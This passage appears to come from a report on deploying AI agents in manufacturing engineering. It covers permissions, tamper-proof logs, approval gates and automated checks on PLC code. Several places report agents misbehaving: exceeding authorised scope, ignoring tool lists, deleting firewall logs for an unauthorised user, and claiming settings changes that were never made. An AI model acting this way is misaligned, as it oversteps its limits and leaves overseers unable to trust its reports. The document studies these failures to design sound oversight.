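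The engineers' habits probably worsened the results of a weak model. They asked the agent for every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it regenerated large parts of the code, sometimes whole modules. Fares and Herbold observed that the first answers were often a good starting point, but the code became less correct as the conversations grew long. Laban and colleagues found that a few sudden, large losses caused most of the damage to documents, so each unnecessary rewrite risks such a loss. Making small edits by hand avoids that risk. Long conversations can't fully explain the poor results, however, because the engineers also sent between 8 and 16 prompts each when generating routines, and those solutions were acceptable.

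Fares and Herbold emphasise inexperience as the explanation. The only engineer to finish a task with the agent on the second day used AI almost daily, while the one who rarely or never used AI finished none on either day. They conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. But the frequent AI user also recorded the fastest time without the agent on four of the six task types, so he may just be a faster worker. Four people are too few to separate these explanations. After eight weeks in which they were free to practise with the agent, the engineers did not finish a larger share of tasks with it.

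The agent also had no access to RobotStudio, the simulator in which engineers at AKE watch the robot move, and saw only the code. This probably hurt its performance at reversing paths and stacking batteries, where the right code depends on the space around the robot. It probably mattered less for copying and adapting routines, which mostly involves names and calls in the program text.

All of these conditions applied at once, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. For the copying task, a weak model combined with repeated rewriting of existing code seems the most likely cause. The trial also gives a reason not to rely on engineers' impressions. After finishing one of nine tasks with the agent on the second day, the engineers still leaned slightly towards agreeing that it sped up development, with an average of 3.33 out of 5.

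### An example: two revisions of a bill of materials

A bill of materials lists every part in a product, with its part number and quantity. When a customer sends a new revision to a contract manufacturer of circuit boards, an engineer has to find out what changed before the purchasing department orders parts or anyone sets up the assembly machine. This is one of the tedious jobs that a manufacturing engineer described to Edwards and colleagues.

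An agent could read both revisions and the customer's change note, then write a report listing each part that the customer added, removed or altered. It would leave both lists as they are. If the two files use the same columns and part numbers, a conventional comparison program can do the whole job. The agent becomes useful when the customer has renamed columns, split one line into two, or replaced a part with an equivalent from another maker.

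An agent that reviews design changes should leave the basic comparison to a conventional program. *LOGIC* (2026), a benchmark built on revisions of aerospace electrical designs, divides the work this way. A program lists every difference between the old design and the new one. The language model then reads the engineer's change request and either selects the differences the engineer intended or declines to answer. The model cannot report a difference that the program did not find.

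The task passes the first test if customers send revisions often, and the second if they send spreadsheets instead of scans. A correct report is easy to define because applying the listed changes to the old revision must produce the new one. Errors are reversible as long as the report goes to an engineer and not directly into the purchasing system. It takes some arithmetic to tell whether checking the report is less work than writing it.

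### Working out the time saved

Let *M* be the time an engineer needs to compare the revisions by hand, *P* the time to give the agent its files and instructions, and *R* the time to review its report. Let *q* be the probability that the engineer discards the report and does the comparison herself. She spends *P* and *R* every time, and *M* as well in a fraction *q* of cases. The average saving per revision is therefore

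S = M − (P + R + qM)

Take *M* = 40 minutes, *P* = 5 and *R* = 12. These are invented numbers, which a firm should replace with its own timings. They give

S = 40 − (5 + 12 + 40q) = 23 − 40q minutes

If the engineer never has to discard a report, she saves 23 minutes. If she discards one in four, she saves 13 minutes on average, and if she discards half, she saves only 3. She breaks even when the fraction she discards, *q*, reaches 23/40 = 0.575. Above that, she spends more time with the agent than without it, even though up to 42.5% of its reports are usable.

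Review time matters as much as the agent's reliability. If the report gives no row numbers and the engineer needs 20 minutes to check it, the saving falls to 15 − 40*q* minutes and reaches zero at *q* = 0.375. If she needs 35 minutes, she saves nothing even with a perfect agent. A firm can therefore gain more from a report that is easy to check than from a slightly better model.

For the first test, the firm can calculate how many revisions it needs to recover the setup time. If setting up the agent takes 40 hours and each revision then saves 13 minutes, it needs 185 revisions, which takes more than a year at three a week.

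The formula leaves out waiting time, on the assumption that the engineer does something else while the agent runs. It also treats every rejected report as worthless, although she could often correct one line and keep the rest, which would increase the saving.

The most serious omission is the errors she fails to notice. If she cut her review from 12 minutes to 2, the calculated saving would rise by ten minutes, even if she missed more errors. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust using an AI model as the reviewer, which checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When he told it that the draft's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently.

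Lijo addresses this by calculating how much extra work a missed error would have to cause to cancel the time saved. Suppose the engineer saves 15 minutes per revision, allowing for the one report in five she discards, and three more reports in every hundred contain a missed change than when she worked by hand. The break-even point is 15/0.03 = 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours of work per missed change. Correcting a wrong label on a drawing would take less time than that, so the agent would still be worth using, but reworking a batch of 200 boards with the wrong capacitor could easily take longer, and the firm would lose time overall.

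## Setting what the agent may read, change and run

The bill-of-materials agent's task is to compare two revisions of a parts list and report the differences. That description alone does not stop it from correcting the list, emailing the customer or changing an order in the ERP system. The firm could forbid these actions in the agent's instructions, but this would not enforce the limit, because the model may not follow them. Agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026 incidents, one of which led the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) to warn again against giving agents broad access.

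*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that three language models did not reliably keep to explicit written lists of the tools they could use. The researchers then put a filter between the model and the tools that showed the model only the permitted tools and checked each call again. Unauthorised calls fell to zero. The filter runs outside the model, so it works the same way with any model, but it depends on the firm giving it the right list and on nobody tampering with the sign-in system.

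### From a task to permissions

Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, under which an account gets only the access its task needs. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call every tool connected to it, including those its current task doesn't need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent sees, when it may call them, what inputs it may give them, how much data it gets back, and how much of its authority it may pass to another agent. For example, when the parts-list agent looks up a capacitor's voltage rating, the reply doesn't have to include the price the firm pays.

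**Separate credentials.** The agent should have its own account. If it signs in as an engineer, it can do everything that engineer can, and the records won't show which of them made a change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns against sharing one unchanging key among several agents, because anyone who stole the key could pose as any of them.

A separate account can still be too powerful. The same guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A user with no right to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to delete them, and the agent does so because its own account allows it. The software should therefore check both the user's rights and the agent's at every call. If it checks only at start-up, it will keep allowing an action after an administrator withdraws the right to perform it.

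**Read-only sources and a work area.** The agent reads the customer's files through an account that cannot change them, so the originals stay intact even if the agent tries to "correct" them. It writes its report to a separate folder, and only a person can move anything from that folder into the firm's released data.

An agent can be given a fixed list of tools instead of a general command line, which would let it do anything its account allows. For example, a tool that compares revisions can accept just a job number and two revision letters. Its inputs are typed, meaning that the software specifies what kind of value each field takes and rejects anything else. This check would still accept another customer's job number, because it has the right form, so the software should fill in the number from the job the engineer has open.

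**Limits on steps and spending** stop an agent that keeps repeating itself. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) limited each attempt to 60 steps and 1,500 seconds in an evaluation using records from a Korean air-handling plant. The PLC programming assistant in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025) stops repairing its code after three attempts to compile it. A firm can also cap the model fees for each job. When a run reaches a limit, the software should mark the result as unfinished so that nobody mistakes it for a complete one.

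**Approval before an outside effect.** An agent should not send an email, place an order or release a drawing until a person approves that particular action. *Lightfall* (2026), a control platform for synchrotron X-ray beamlines, shows the operator a yes-or-no prompt before the agent can take a high-stakes action. The equipment's own controllers still block unsafe commands, whether they come from the agent or a person.

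The parts-list agent needs no such approvals while it runs, because none of its tools has an outside effect. Its permissions could look like this:

| Item | Read | Change | Run | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This job's two revisions and change note | Yes | No | – | Read-only account |
| List of approved equivalent parts | Yes | No | – | Read-only account |
| Work folder for this job | Yes | Yes | – | Folder rights |
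| Comparison program | – | No | On this job's files only | Typed inputs; software supplies the job number |
| Other jobs and customers | No | No | – | No folder rights |
| ERP and PLM systems | No | No | No | No account |
| Email and websites | No | No | No | No tool; network block |
| Agent's instructions and tool list | Yes | No | – | Files owned by an administrator |
| Log of the agent's actions | No | No | – | Separate logging program |

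The software could also end each run after 40 tool calls, ten minutes or $2 in model fees. These values are invented. A firm can set its own by running the agent on old jobs and allowing somewhat more than the longest successful run needed.

Permissions can also be too narrow. If the agent couldn't read the list of approved equivalents, it would have to flag every replaced capacitor, and the engineer would have to look each one up. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused requests and extra work for users, as well as the attacks the limits prevent.

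### A test of typed actions in business software

Typed inputs matter more when an agent may change shared records. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) tested them in an application for managing clients, tasks and invoices. The model could only propose one of six actions, such as creating a client, and could not write to the database directly.

Each action had a typed action contract that listed the fields it needed, the permission the user had to have, the rules for valid data, and the application function that would carry out the change. The application used the same rules when a person filled in a form. If a request to update a client matched several clients, the software returned all of them and waited for the user to choose. It also waited for approval before running a sequence of consequential actions.

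Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks on a test copy of the application, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They ran each task once with all the limits on and once with three of them switched off. With those off, the model saw every action regardless of the user's permissions, the software skipped its checks on the data, and approvals went through automatically. The application's own checks on users and workspaces stayed on throughout.

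The percentages they report for each group of tasks correspond to these counts:

| What the tasks tested | Tasks | Completed with limits | Completed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the user may not take | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests with missing information | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names that match several records | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Several actions in sequence | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Records in another workspace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
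| Ordinary permitted work | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Actions not yet published to the model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 23 | 17 |

A task counted as completed if it had the right outcome, which for a forbidden action meant that nothing changed. Six tasks were completed only with the limits in place, and five of them involved ambiguous names or sequences of actions.

Without the limits, the model made two unsafe changes. It once added a note to the wrong client and once entered data for the wrong client. The application's remaining checks allowed both because the user had permission to make such changes and the data was in the right form. With the limits on, the model made no unsafe changes, but two tasks remained unfinished.

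The limits probably also helped by producing better error messages. When a user asked for a new client but gave only a company name, the software listed the missing fields and the model asked the user for them. Without the limits, the model got a general error and guessed values until the application accepted its third attempt. Sohail and Haider count both runs as completed. In a parts list, though, a wrong guess that passes the check would be worse than an error message.

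The test is too small to show how much a manufacturer would gain. Sohail and Haider evaluated their own system, ran each task once per condition, and chose many of the tasks to provoke the failures that the limits were meant to prevent. They switched off all three limits together, so the results can't show how much each one contributed. A stronger model might have asked which client the user meant without help from the software. They also claim that the system with limits was 13.5 times as fast as manual work, but they took the manual times from industry benchmarks instead of timing people on these tasks.

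The wrong-client error is the finding most likely to apply to engineering. An agent with correct permissions could compare the wrong revision of a parts list, or read the drawing of a similar bracket, and still pass every check on permissions and data types. The same remedy should also work. If a search finds several matches, the software shows them all and a person chooses.

Engineering content is harder to protect this way. A contract can require a tolerance to be a positive number in millimetres, but it can't check whether the part will fit. Contracts also take work to write. In the trial, missing default values in one contract caused five failed attempts in a row before someone corrected it.

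### The four levels of a PLC assistant

A firm can also sort an agent's tools by the harm they could do. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, do this for an assistant that helps engineers program Mitsubishi PLCs. They built it at Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, a German research institute. The assistant can consult the plant's list of signals, its device labels, the layout of its control modules and its existing programs. It has four levels of tool access:

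| Level | What the engineer does | What the assistant does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Asks a question | Answers in text without calling a tool | None unless someone acts on the answer |
| 2. Code generation | Asks for code | Shows the code in the chat | None until someone uses the code |
| 3. Compilation | Triggers the compiler | Returns the compiler's result and any errors | None on the machine |
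| 4. Deployment | Confirms deployment to the PLC | Loads the program into the PLC | The machine can run the new program |

In the paper's example, the engineer also decides to clear the PLC's stored values and then starts the run. The paper's title calls the assistant an agent, but it works more like a copilot because the engineer triggers every tool. A bounded agent could write and compile code repeatedly on its own, as the 2025 version does for up to three attempts, while the engineer still handles deployment.

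The step from compilation to deployment is much larger than the others. A compiler will accept a program that pushes the wrong part off a conveyor, so a firm would need further tests and a review before deployment. An on-screen confirmation button is also not enough, because a model that can reach the PLC through another tool can deploy a program without anyone pressing it.

Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated the assistant on one small plant that sorts metal discs by colour and can put inserts into them. They had to explain the plant's layout to the model because the signal list did not show where the discs entered or which way the belt moved. They plan to evaluate the assistant quantitatively but have not yet done so. The four levels are a sensible design, but there is no evidence yet that they reduce errors.

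### Five roles for the user

Tool access does not determine how closely a person has to follow the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The last column applies these levels to the parts-list comparison.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | The user's control | Parts-list example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User plans and directs; agent helps on request | Full control of the work | Engineer asks about one line at a time |
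| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work | Can edit the work or take over | Engineer and agent divide the list |
| 3. Consultant | Agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes | Agent asks which differences matter |
| 4. Approver | Agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval | Can approve or reject | Agent asks for help when a file will not open |
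| 5. Observer | Agent makes all the decisions | Can read the log and switch the agent off | Report goes straight to purchasing |

Bounded autonomy is closest to the approver level while the agent is working. It is stricter at the end because a person must accept every result, not just the actions the firm considers risky. The user of the Fraunhofer assistant is mostly an operator.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its access to tools. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools might have to consult its user before each action. The parts-list agent can safely work alone for ten minutes because it can't change anything outside its work folder. If the firm later let the agent edit the ERP system, the firm could require approval for each edit.

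Feng and colleagues warn that users who stop paying attention may approve actions without examining them, and leave open how to prevent this. An engineer who has to approve 30 harmless file reads will probably look less carefully at the one request that matters. It is better to permit harmless actions in advance, remove tools the task doesn't need, and save approvals for the few actions with serious effects.

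Feng and colleagues proposed the five levels but did not test whether they make agents safer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted them to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves. This shows that the levels are a useful vocabulary, but not that they predict harm. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates of an agent's maximum autonomy, which developers would have to renew whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A firm could apply the same rule to its permission table, so that nobody adds a tool without reviewing the whole table.

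### Records of the agent's work

The engineer who accepts a report needs to know what the agent did, and the agent's own account may be false. In 14 live runs at the Korean plant, Joo and Kim let agents change settings only through a program that checked and recorded every command. It refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. In at least four runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for more than three hours but reported five changes and gave readings that seemed to confirm four of them. Software outside the model therefore has to write the log, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

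For each tool call, the log should record the time, the user, the job, the exact inputs and the result, or the reason for a refusal. Sohail and Haider's system gives every entry for a task the same identifier, so a reviewer can follow the task from proposal through approval to execution. The parts-list log would show whether the agent had opened both revisions before it reported that nothing had changed. Repeated refusals could mean that the agent lacks a permission it needs or that it is trying to work outside its task. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises organisations to set up alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt the agent.

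A log of tool calls may show that the agent saved a file but not what it changed. A conventional program should therefore compare the file before and after and list every line added, removed or altered, because a summary written by the model could easily omit the kind of damage that Laban and colleagues found in edited documents. The parts-list agent shouldn't change the customer's files at all. The software can confirm this by comparing each file's checksum, a short code derived from its contents, before and after the run. CAD models are harder to check because a line-by-line comparison means little to an engineer, who needs software that highlights the changed geometry.

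The record should also include the exact model version, the instructions, the tool definitions and the revisions of the input files. Sohail and Haider replaced one OpenAI model with another by editing a single configuration value, so a firm could easily change models without the people who review the reports noticing. If a model version turns out to misread part numbers, the firm can use the record to find every report that version produced, though recording the version doesn't guarantee the same answer on a second run.

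The engineer can easily undo the parts-list agent's work by deleting the report and starting again. If an agent may edit shared records, the software has to save the previous version before each change and be able to restore it. In released engineering data, the restored content should get a new revision number so that the history stays complete. Sohail and Haider also keep old versions of the list of actions available to the model, so an administrator can reverse a mistaken change to that list.

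A firm can restore data only in systems that still hold the old version. If the purchasing department has already ordered 5,000 of the wrong capacitor, restoring the parts list will not cancel the order.

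## Checking the output automatically

The parts-list agent can stay within its permissions and still overlook a changed capacitor, because permissions only limit what it can access. A conventional program can automatically check the output before a person sees it and reject some of the bad results. PLC code is a useful example because engineers had compilers, model checkers and plant simulators for it before anyone used a language model to write it.

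### What each check can find

| Check | What it does | Error it can find | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Translates the program for a particular PLC | A misspelt variable; a number stored in a yes-or-no signal | Well-formed code that does the wrong thing |
| Static rules | Search the program text for breaches of the firm's standards | A forbidden name; a timer that the program declares but never uses | Most faults in behaviour |
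| Model checker | Searches every reachable state of a mathematical model of the program for one that breaks a stated property | A rare sequence of inputs that defeats an interlock | A property nobody stated; anything outside the model |
| Simulation with a plant model | Runs the program against simulated machinery that sends back sensor signals | A lift that rises before the gripper has hold of the part | A scenario nobody ran; physics the plant model leaves out |
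| Test on hardware | Runs the program on the real controller, with simulated or real machinery | A slow sensor; a signal on the wrong terminal | A situation nobody tried, perhaps because it was too dangerous |

A compiler can also reject code that works. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes correct reference programs for 100 control tasks, but one open-source compiler rejected 31 of them over the notation for converting numbers and mixing number types. A firm should therefore check code with the compiler for its own make of PLC.

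Static rules take little effort to apply but cover a narrow range of problems. Kersting and colleagues used such rules to select training examples for a small local model. They discarded programs that declared a function block (a reusable piece of control code, such as a timer) without calling it, and programs with forbidden or single-letter names. These rules make code easier to read and catch some careless omissions, but they can't show whether a machine will stop when it should.

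The lift example in the table comes from Kim and colleagues. The program sends a gripper the command to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift goes up without the part. The commands are in the right order, so the fault appears only in a test that models the gripper's speed. A closed-loop simulation does this. The program's outputs move the simulated machinery, and the machinery's new position determines the sensor readings on the next cycle.

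A real controller may still behave differently from a simulated one. Kim and colleagues ran the same programs on two software versions of a PLC and got different signal records in 18 of 5,570 cases, because the two versions converted times or handled oversized numbers differently. None of these differences changed whether a program passed. Kersting and Benndorf consider compilation insufficient for judging whether PLC code works, and call for expert review or hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real PLC controls a simulated plant.

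### A motor that runs with the guard open

Suppose an agent receives this requirement: "Two buttons start and stop the motor. The motor must not run while the guard is open." It writes the following program in Structured Text, a PLC language that looks like Pascal:

```
PROGRAM Main
VAR
    StartButton : BOOL;  (* TRUE while pressed *)
    StopButton  : BOOL;  (* TRUE while pressed *)
    GuardClosed : BOOL;  (* TRUE while the guard is closed *)
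    Motor       : BOOL;  (* TRUE runs the motor *)
END_VAR

IF StartButton AND GuardClosed THEN
    Motor := TRUE;
ELSIF StopButton THEN
    Motor := FALSE;
END_IF;
END_PROGRAM
```

The PLC runs these lines once per cycle, called a scan. `Motor` keeps its value from one scan to the next unless a line changes it.

The program is well formed, so it compiles once an engineer has connected the variables to the PLC's terminals. It also passes typical static checks, because the names are clear and it uses every variable.

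A simulation could easily miss the fault too. An engineer might sensibly check that the motor starts when start is pressed with the guard closed, stops when stop is pressed, and stays off when start is pressed with the guard open. The motor would behave correctly in all three cases.

A model checker needs the requirement as a precise property. Here, the property is that whenever the motor is on at the end of a scan, the guard is closed:

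AG (Motor → GuardClosed)

AG stands for "in every state the program can reach", and the arrow means "implies". The model checker lets the buttons and the guard take any value on each scan. Three inputs and one remembered value have only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the search takes almost no time. It produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation:

| Scan | StartButton | StopButton | GuardClosed | Motor at end of scan |
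|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| 2 | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE |

In scan 1, the operator starts the motor normally. In scan 2, someone has opened the guard, but neither condition in the program is true, so `Motor` keeps its old value. The program checks the guard when the motor starts and ignores it afterwards. This correction checks it on every scan:

```
IF StopButton OR NOT GuardClosed THEN
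    Motor := FALSE;
ELSIF StartButton THEN
    Motor := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

Whenever the guard is open, the program now reaches the line that switches the motor off, so the property holds in every reachable state. The new order also lets the stop button override the start button. In the first version, pressing both buttons with the guard closed started the motor, but the model checker did not report this because nobody had stated a property about it.

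The proof has other gaps. If somebody wedges the start button down, the motor restarts as soon as the guard closes, and the property still holds. The model also omits the possibility of a stuck relay and the delay between the guard opening and the PLC reading the sensor. A hardware test could measure that delay. On a real machine, this protection would often belong in the separate safety controller.

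### When the requirement is wrong

Suppose the motor drives a saw blade that keeps turning for eight seconds after the power goes off. The corrected program keeps the motor off while the guard is open, which is all the requirement specifies. The requirement should have specified that the guard must stay locked until the blade has stopped.

The program passes the compiler and the static rules, and the model checker proves its property. It also passes a simulation whose pass condition compares the motor signal with the guard, and a hardware test that measures how quickly the relay opens. Even so, somebody can open the guard and touch a blade that is still turning. A more detailed plant model would show the blade turning, but the simulation would count this as a failure only if someone had defined it as one. An engineer standing at the machine might well notice the problem because she knows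 what the guard is for.

Mistakes in stated properties are common even in published test sets. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused 117 PLC programming tasks from earlier research and revised 53 of them after PLC engineers audited the set. The faults included wrong constants, contradictions, and tautologies, which are properties that every program satisfies. Tautologies are particularly misleading because the report shows a pass for a check that could not fail.

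### Code that compiles and code that works

The early systems showed that feedback from checking tools helps. LLM4PLC (2024) returned errors from a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker to the language model, with an engineer guiding the process. According to Kersting and Benndorf, this raised its success rate on a manufacturing testbed from 47% to 72%. The later Agents4PLC divided the work among several agents and needed no engineer in the loop. With GPT-4o, it produced verifiable code at a rate of 68% on 16 easy tasks and 42.3% on seven medium ones. These tasks were few and small, and passing the model checker did not guarantee that the code would work in a plant.

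Generated code has since become much more likely to compile. Kersting and colleagues sent 100 requests for Mitsubishi PLC code to GPT-5, and 87% of the programs compiled when the model could search the vendor's documentation, compared with 56% when it couldn't. A small model they trained for the task, which can run on an engineering laptop, reached 86%.

In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) worked with larger specifications at ABB, which makes control systems for process plants. Their system reads a control narrative, a prose description of how a plant should behave, and draws a diagram of connected function blocks. They tested it with GPT-5 on 65 sections from ten narratives, covering plants such as a refinery and a paper mill. A language model had written the narratives from textbooks and plant diagrams, and control engineers had reviewed them. The system made 98.6%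 of the connections correctly, judged against reference diagrams that experts had checked.

That percentage covers only the connections that define the main control strategy, about three per diagram, while the reference diagrams have between 3 and 68 connections each. Koziolek and colleagues left out what they call glue logic, such as Boolean expressions and timers, because engineers can write it in many valid ways. Interlocks often consist of this logic, so a diagram could score 100% and still contain the guard error. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the diagrams by simulation. They rely on tested function blocks and on the simulation and acceptance tests that plants already require.

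Their estimate that the system saves 94% to 96% of an engineer's time also leaves out checking whether the logic is right, which they put at a median of 42.8 minutes per section. They reason that hand-drawn diagrams need the same check, and adding it to both the automated and manual times reduces the saving to 63% to 72%, still a large gain if the estimates are right. The team calculated these times from the size of the diagrams rather than by timing engineers.

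Tu and colleagues turned the same 65 sections into programming tasks in Structured Text and ran the resulting programs. Each program had to fit into an existing project and produce the same output signals as a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios. Across seven language models, programs from their own system, SemaPLC, compiled on an average of 89.4% of the tasks but scored an average of only 52.2 out of 100 for matching the reference outputs. With GPT-5.5, every program compiled and the score was 65.4. A program can match some outputs and miss others, so the score is not the percentage of programs that worked. The scoring may also be too strict, since an output that differs slightly from the reference counts as wrong even if the plant would have run well.

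PLCWorld avoids that problem by testing what each program makes simulated machinery do. Kim and colleagues built 100 tasks, such as picking up a part or moving two axes together, and a simulated plant for each. They ran every program under several conditions, for example with a slower gripper, for a total of 473 cases. A program completes a case if the plant reaches the required state in time, however the code is written. The simulator separately records any breach of a safety rule. The reference programs passed all 473 cases, and four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions.

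Code that compiles can still fail in closed-loop simulation. Kim and colleagues adapted LLM4PLC and a similar system, AutoPLC, to their tasks and ran both with GPT-5.5. Of the programs that each system's compiler accepted, 208 of 469 from LLM4PLC (44%) and 179 of 452 from AutoPLC (40%) failed the task, broke a safety rule, or did both.

Failures depended heavily on the type of task. Without any checking tools, GPT-5.5 completed 84% of easy cases, which involve a single function, and 84% of medium ones, where several functions serve one job. It completed only 24.5% of hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment or space. In 16 cases, its program completed the task but broke a safety rule on the way. Across all the systems, 2,429 cases had no valid finish by the final deadline. Doubling that deadline led to a valid finish in only 45 of them, so most of these programs were probably stuck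 rather than slow.

The failure rate at a particular factory may differ from 40% to 44%. Fifteen of the 50 tasks in each half of the benchmark are hard, so a firm that only wants code for single conveyors should expect better results. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plants with physical equipment, and the simulator leaves out contact forces, so real machinery could also expose faults that the simulator misses.

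### How much the checks improve the code

Tu and colleagues measured the gain by adding one check at a time to the same agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 65 project tasks. In the specification review, the agent uses a checklist to compare its code with the requirement. In the running test, it sets the inputs of a live program and looks at the outputs. If a check fails, the agent has a limited number of attempts to repair the code.

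| Checks | Programs that compile | Output score (0–100) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Specification review | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| + compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| + running test | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

The running test raised the output score by more than ten points but barely changed how many programs compiled. The gain came mainly from getting programs to run. The share of output checks that failed because a program did not build or run fell from 19.7% to 3.3%, while the share with a wrong value rose from 16.6% to 24.4%. That rise doesn't necessarily mean the code got worse, because a program that doesn't run has no outputs to compare.

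Running the code in a test can also reveal errors in behaviour that compiling doesn't catch. In one refinery task, the setpoint had to be 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a flow transmitter failed. A draft compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The agent simulated low flow, saw that the setpoint was 2,500 instead of 500, and corrected the code.

SemaPLC also discards all earlier check results whenever the agent edits the program. A small repair can break something that had passed an earlier test. The software compares the delivered file with the version that last compiled, and accepts the agent's claim that a test succeeded only if the log confirms it.

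Kim and colleagues found much less benefit. On PLCWorld, they compared four systems that used GPT-5.5 with checking tools against GPT-5.5 writing each program in one attempt. The number of model calls comes from a separate run on 18 of the tasks.

| Method | Cases completed, of 473 | Cases with a safety breach | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 289 | 88 | 1 |
| LLM4PLC | 274 | 91 | 4 |
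| Agents4PLC | 250 | 85 | 5 |
| AutoPLC | 298 | 73 | 4 |
| SemaPLC | 262 | 90 | 18 |

With one run per method, none of these differences in completed cases is clearly larger than chance alone would produce. The results also depend on how faithfully Kim and colleagues rebuilt each system. For example, they had to rebuild Agents4PLC from its paper because the published software was incomplete.

Model strength may explain part of the disagreement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made many errors that a compiler could catch, while GPT-5.5 made few. On the project tasks, SemaPLC's lead over Agents4PLC shrank from 25.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 1.8 with GPT-5.5. But model strength can't explain all of it, because SemaPLC's tools and instructions still raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.8% to 82.1% on the 117 smaller tasks.

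The content of the checks probably matters too. None of the four systems could run its code against PLCWorld's simulated plants before submitting it. In SemaPLC's running test, the agent sets the sensor inputs itself, so it may supply a signal that the real machinery would never send at that moment. Nobody in these studies tested whether agents improve when a separately built plant model supplies the sensor signals. This would be a worthwhile experiment for a firm that already has such a model.

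Model checkers often failed to produce a result. Each additional yes-or-no signal doubles the number of possible combinations, and the hard motion-control tasks in PLCWorld average 128 input and output signals. Verification of the Agents4PLC programs timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks, with a limit of 120 seconds per attempt. In a separate analysis by Tu and colleagues, the model checker could not decide any of the 174 properties for programs containing timers. This limit is specific to the tools they used, but timers are common in PLC code. Firms should check undecided properties with another kind of test and never record them as passes.

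### Silent errors in factory simulations

Agents can also build simulations, which changes the checking problem because the simulation itself is now the output. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) studies models that represent a factory as a series of events, such as a part arriving at a machine. Planners use these models to decide how many machines, vehicles and storage places to buy.

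The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 written descriptions of 18 tasks, from a single machine to whole production lines. They compared each model Claude built with their own reference model. Throughput, for instance, had to agree within 5%. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model, six hit a usage limit, and 30 produced what the researchers call silent errors, meaning models that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

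The researchers then asked which checks would have caught these errors. The build-and-run check tested whether a model could be built and run briefly without an error or a standstill. Eight behavioural checks looked for contradictions, such as parts disappearing or an operator working at a stopped station. They also planted 45 defects in correct models.

| | Build-and-run check | Behavioural checks | Comparison with reference |
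|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors flagged, of 30 | 0 | 16 | All, by definition |
| Valid models wrongly flagged, of 207 | 0 | 21 | None, by definition |
| Planted defects found, of 45 | 4 | 11 | 32 |

Half of the silent errors were the same mistake. The agent stopped two stations for the operator's break but left the operator assigned to an unfinished part, so the simulation counted the break as work and showed the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. Throughput was right, which made the mistake hard to notice. One behavioural check found all 15 of these errors without a false alarm. But the researchers wrote the checks after seeing how the agents failed, so they would probably work less well on unfamiliar mistakes.

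Nine other errors came from one ambiguous sentence in the task, which stated that demand "has doubled". The starting model already contained the doubled demand, but the agent doubled it again in all nine attempts. Each resulting model was consistent and correctly simulated a factory with twice the intended demand, so no behavioural check could detect the error.

The reference can also be wrong. In a larger test, Opus rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop. Three versions written as ordinary Python programs agreed closely with one another but were about 6% slower than the published model. The researchers traced the difference to the experts' model, in which one operation occupied the wrong crane, and found this error only because independent models disagreed.

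Structural simulation probably has the same weakness. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira cite earlier work in which feedback from running or measuring a design helped language models with CAD, but a stress analysis of the pump bracket will still finish and produce a plausible picture if an agent enters a load of 500 newtons instead of 5,000. Checking only that the calculation finishes is equivalent to the build-and-run check. A stronger check would compare the support forces with the load in the requirements document, or the result with a hand calculation for a simple beam.

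### When the same model writes the code and its tests

If an agent misunderstands a requirement, tests that it writes from the same misunderstanding will pass. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which a gripper has to release a part onto a receiver. A sensor signal called X22 becomes true once the receiver has the part. The Agents4PLC program used X22 to indicate that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. X22 could never become true because the gripper was still holding the part.

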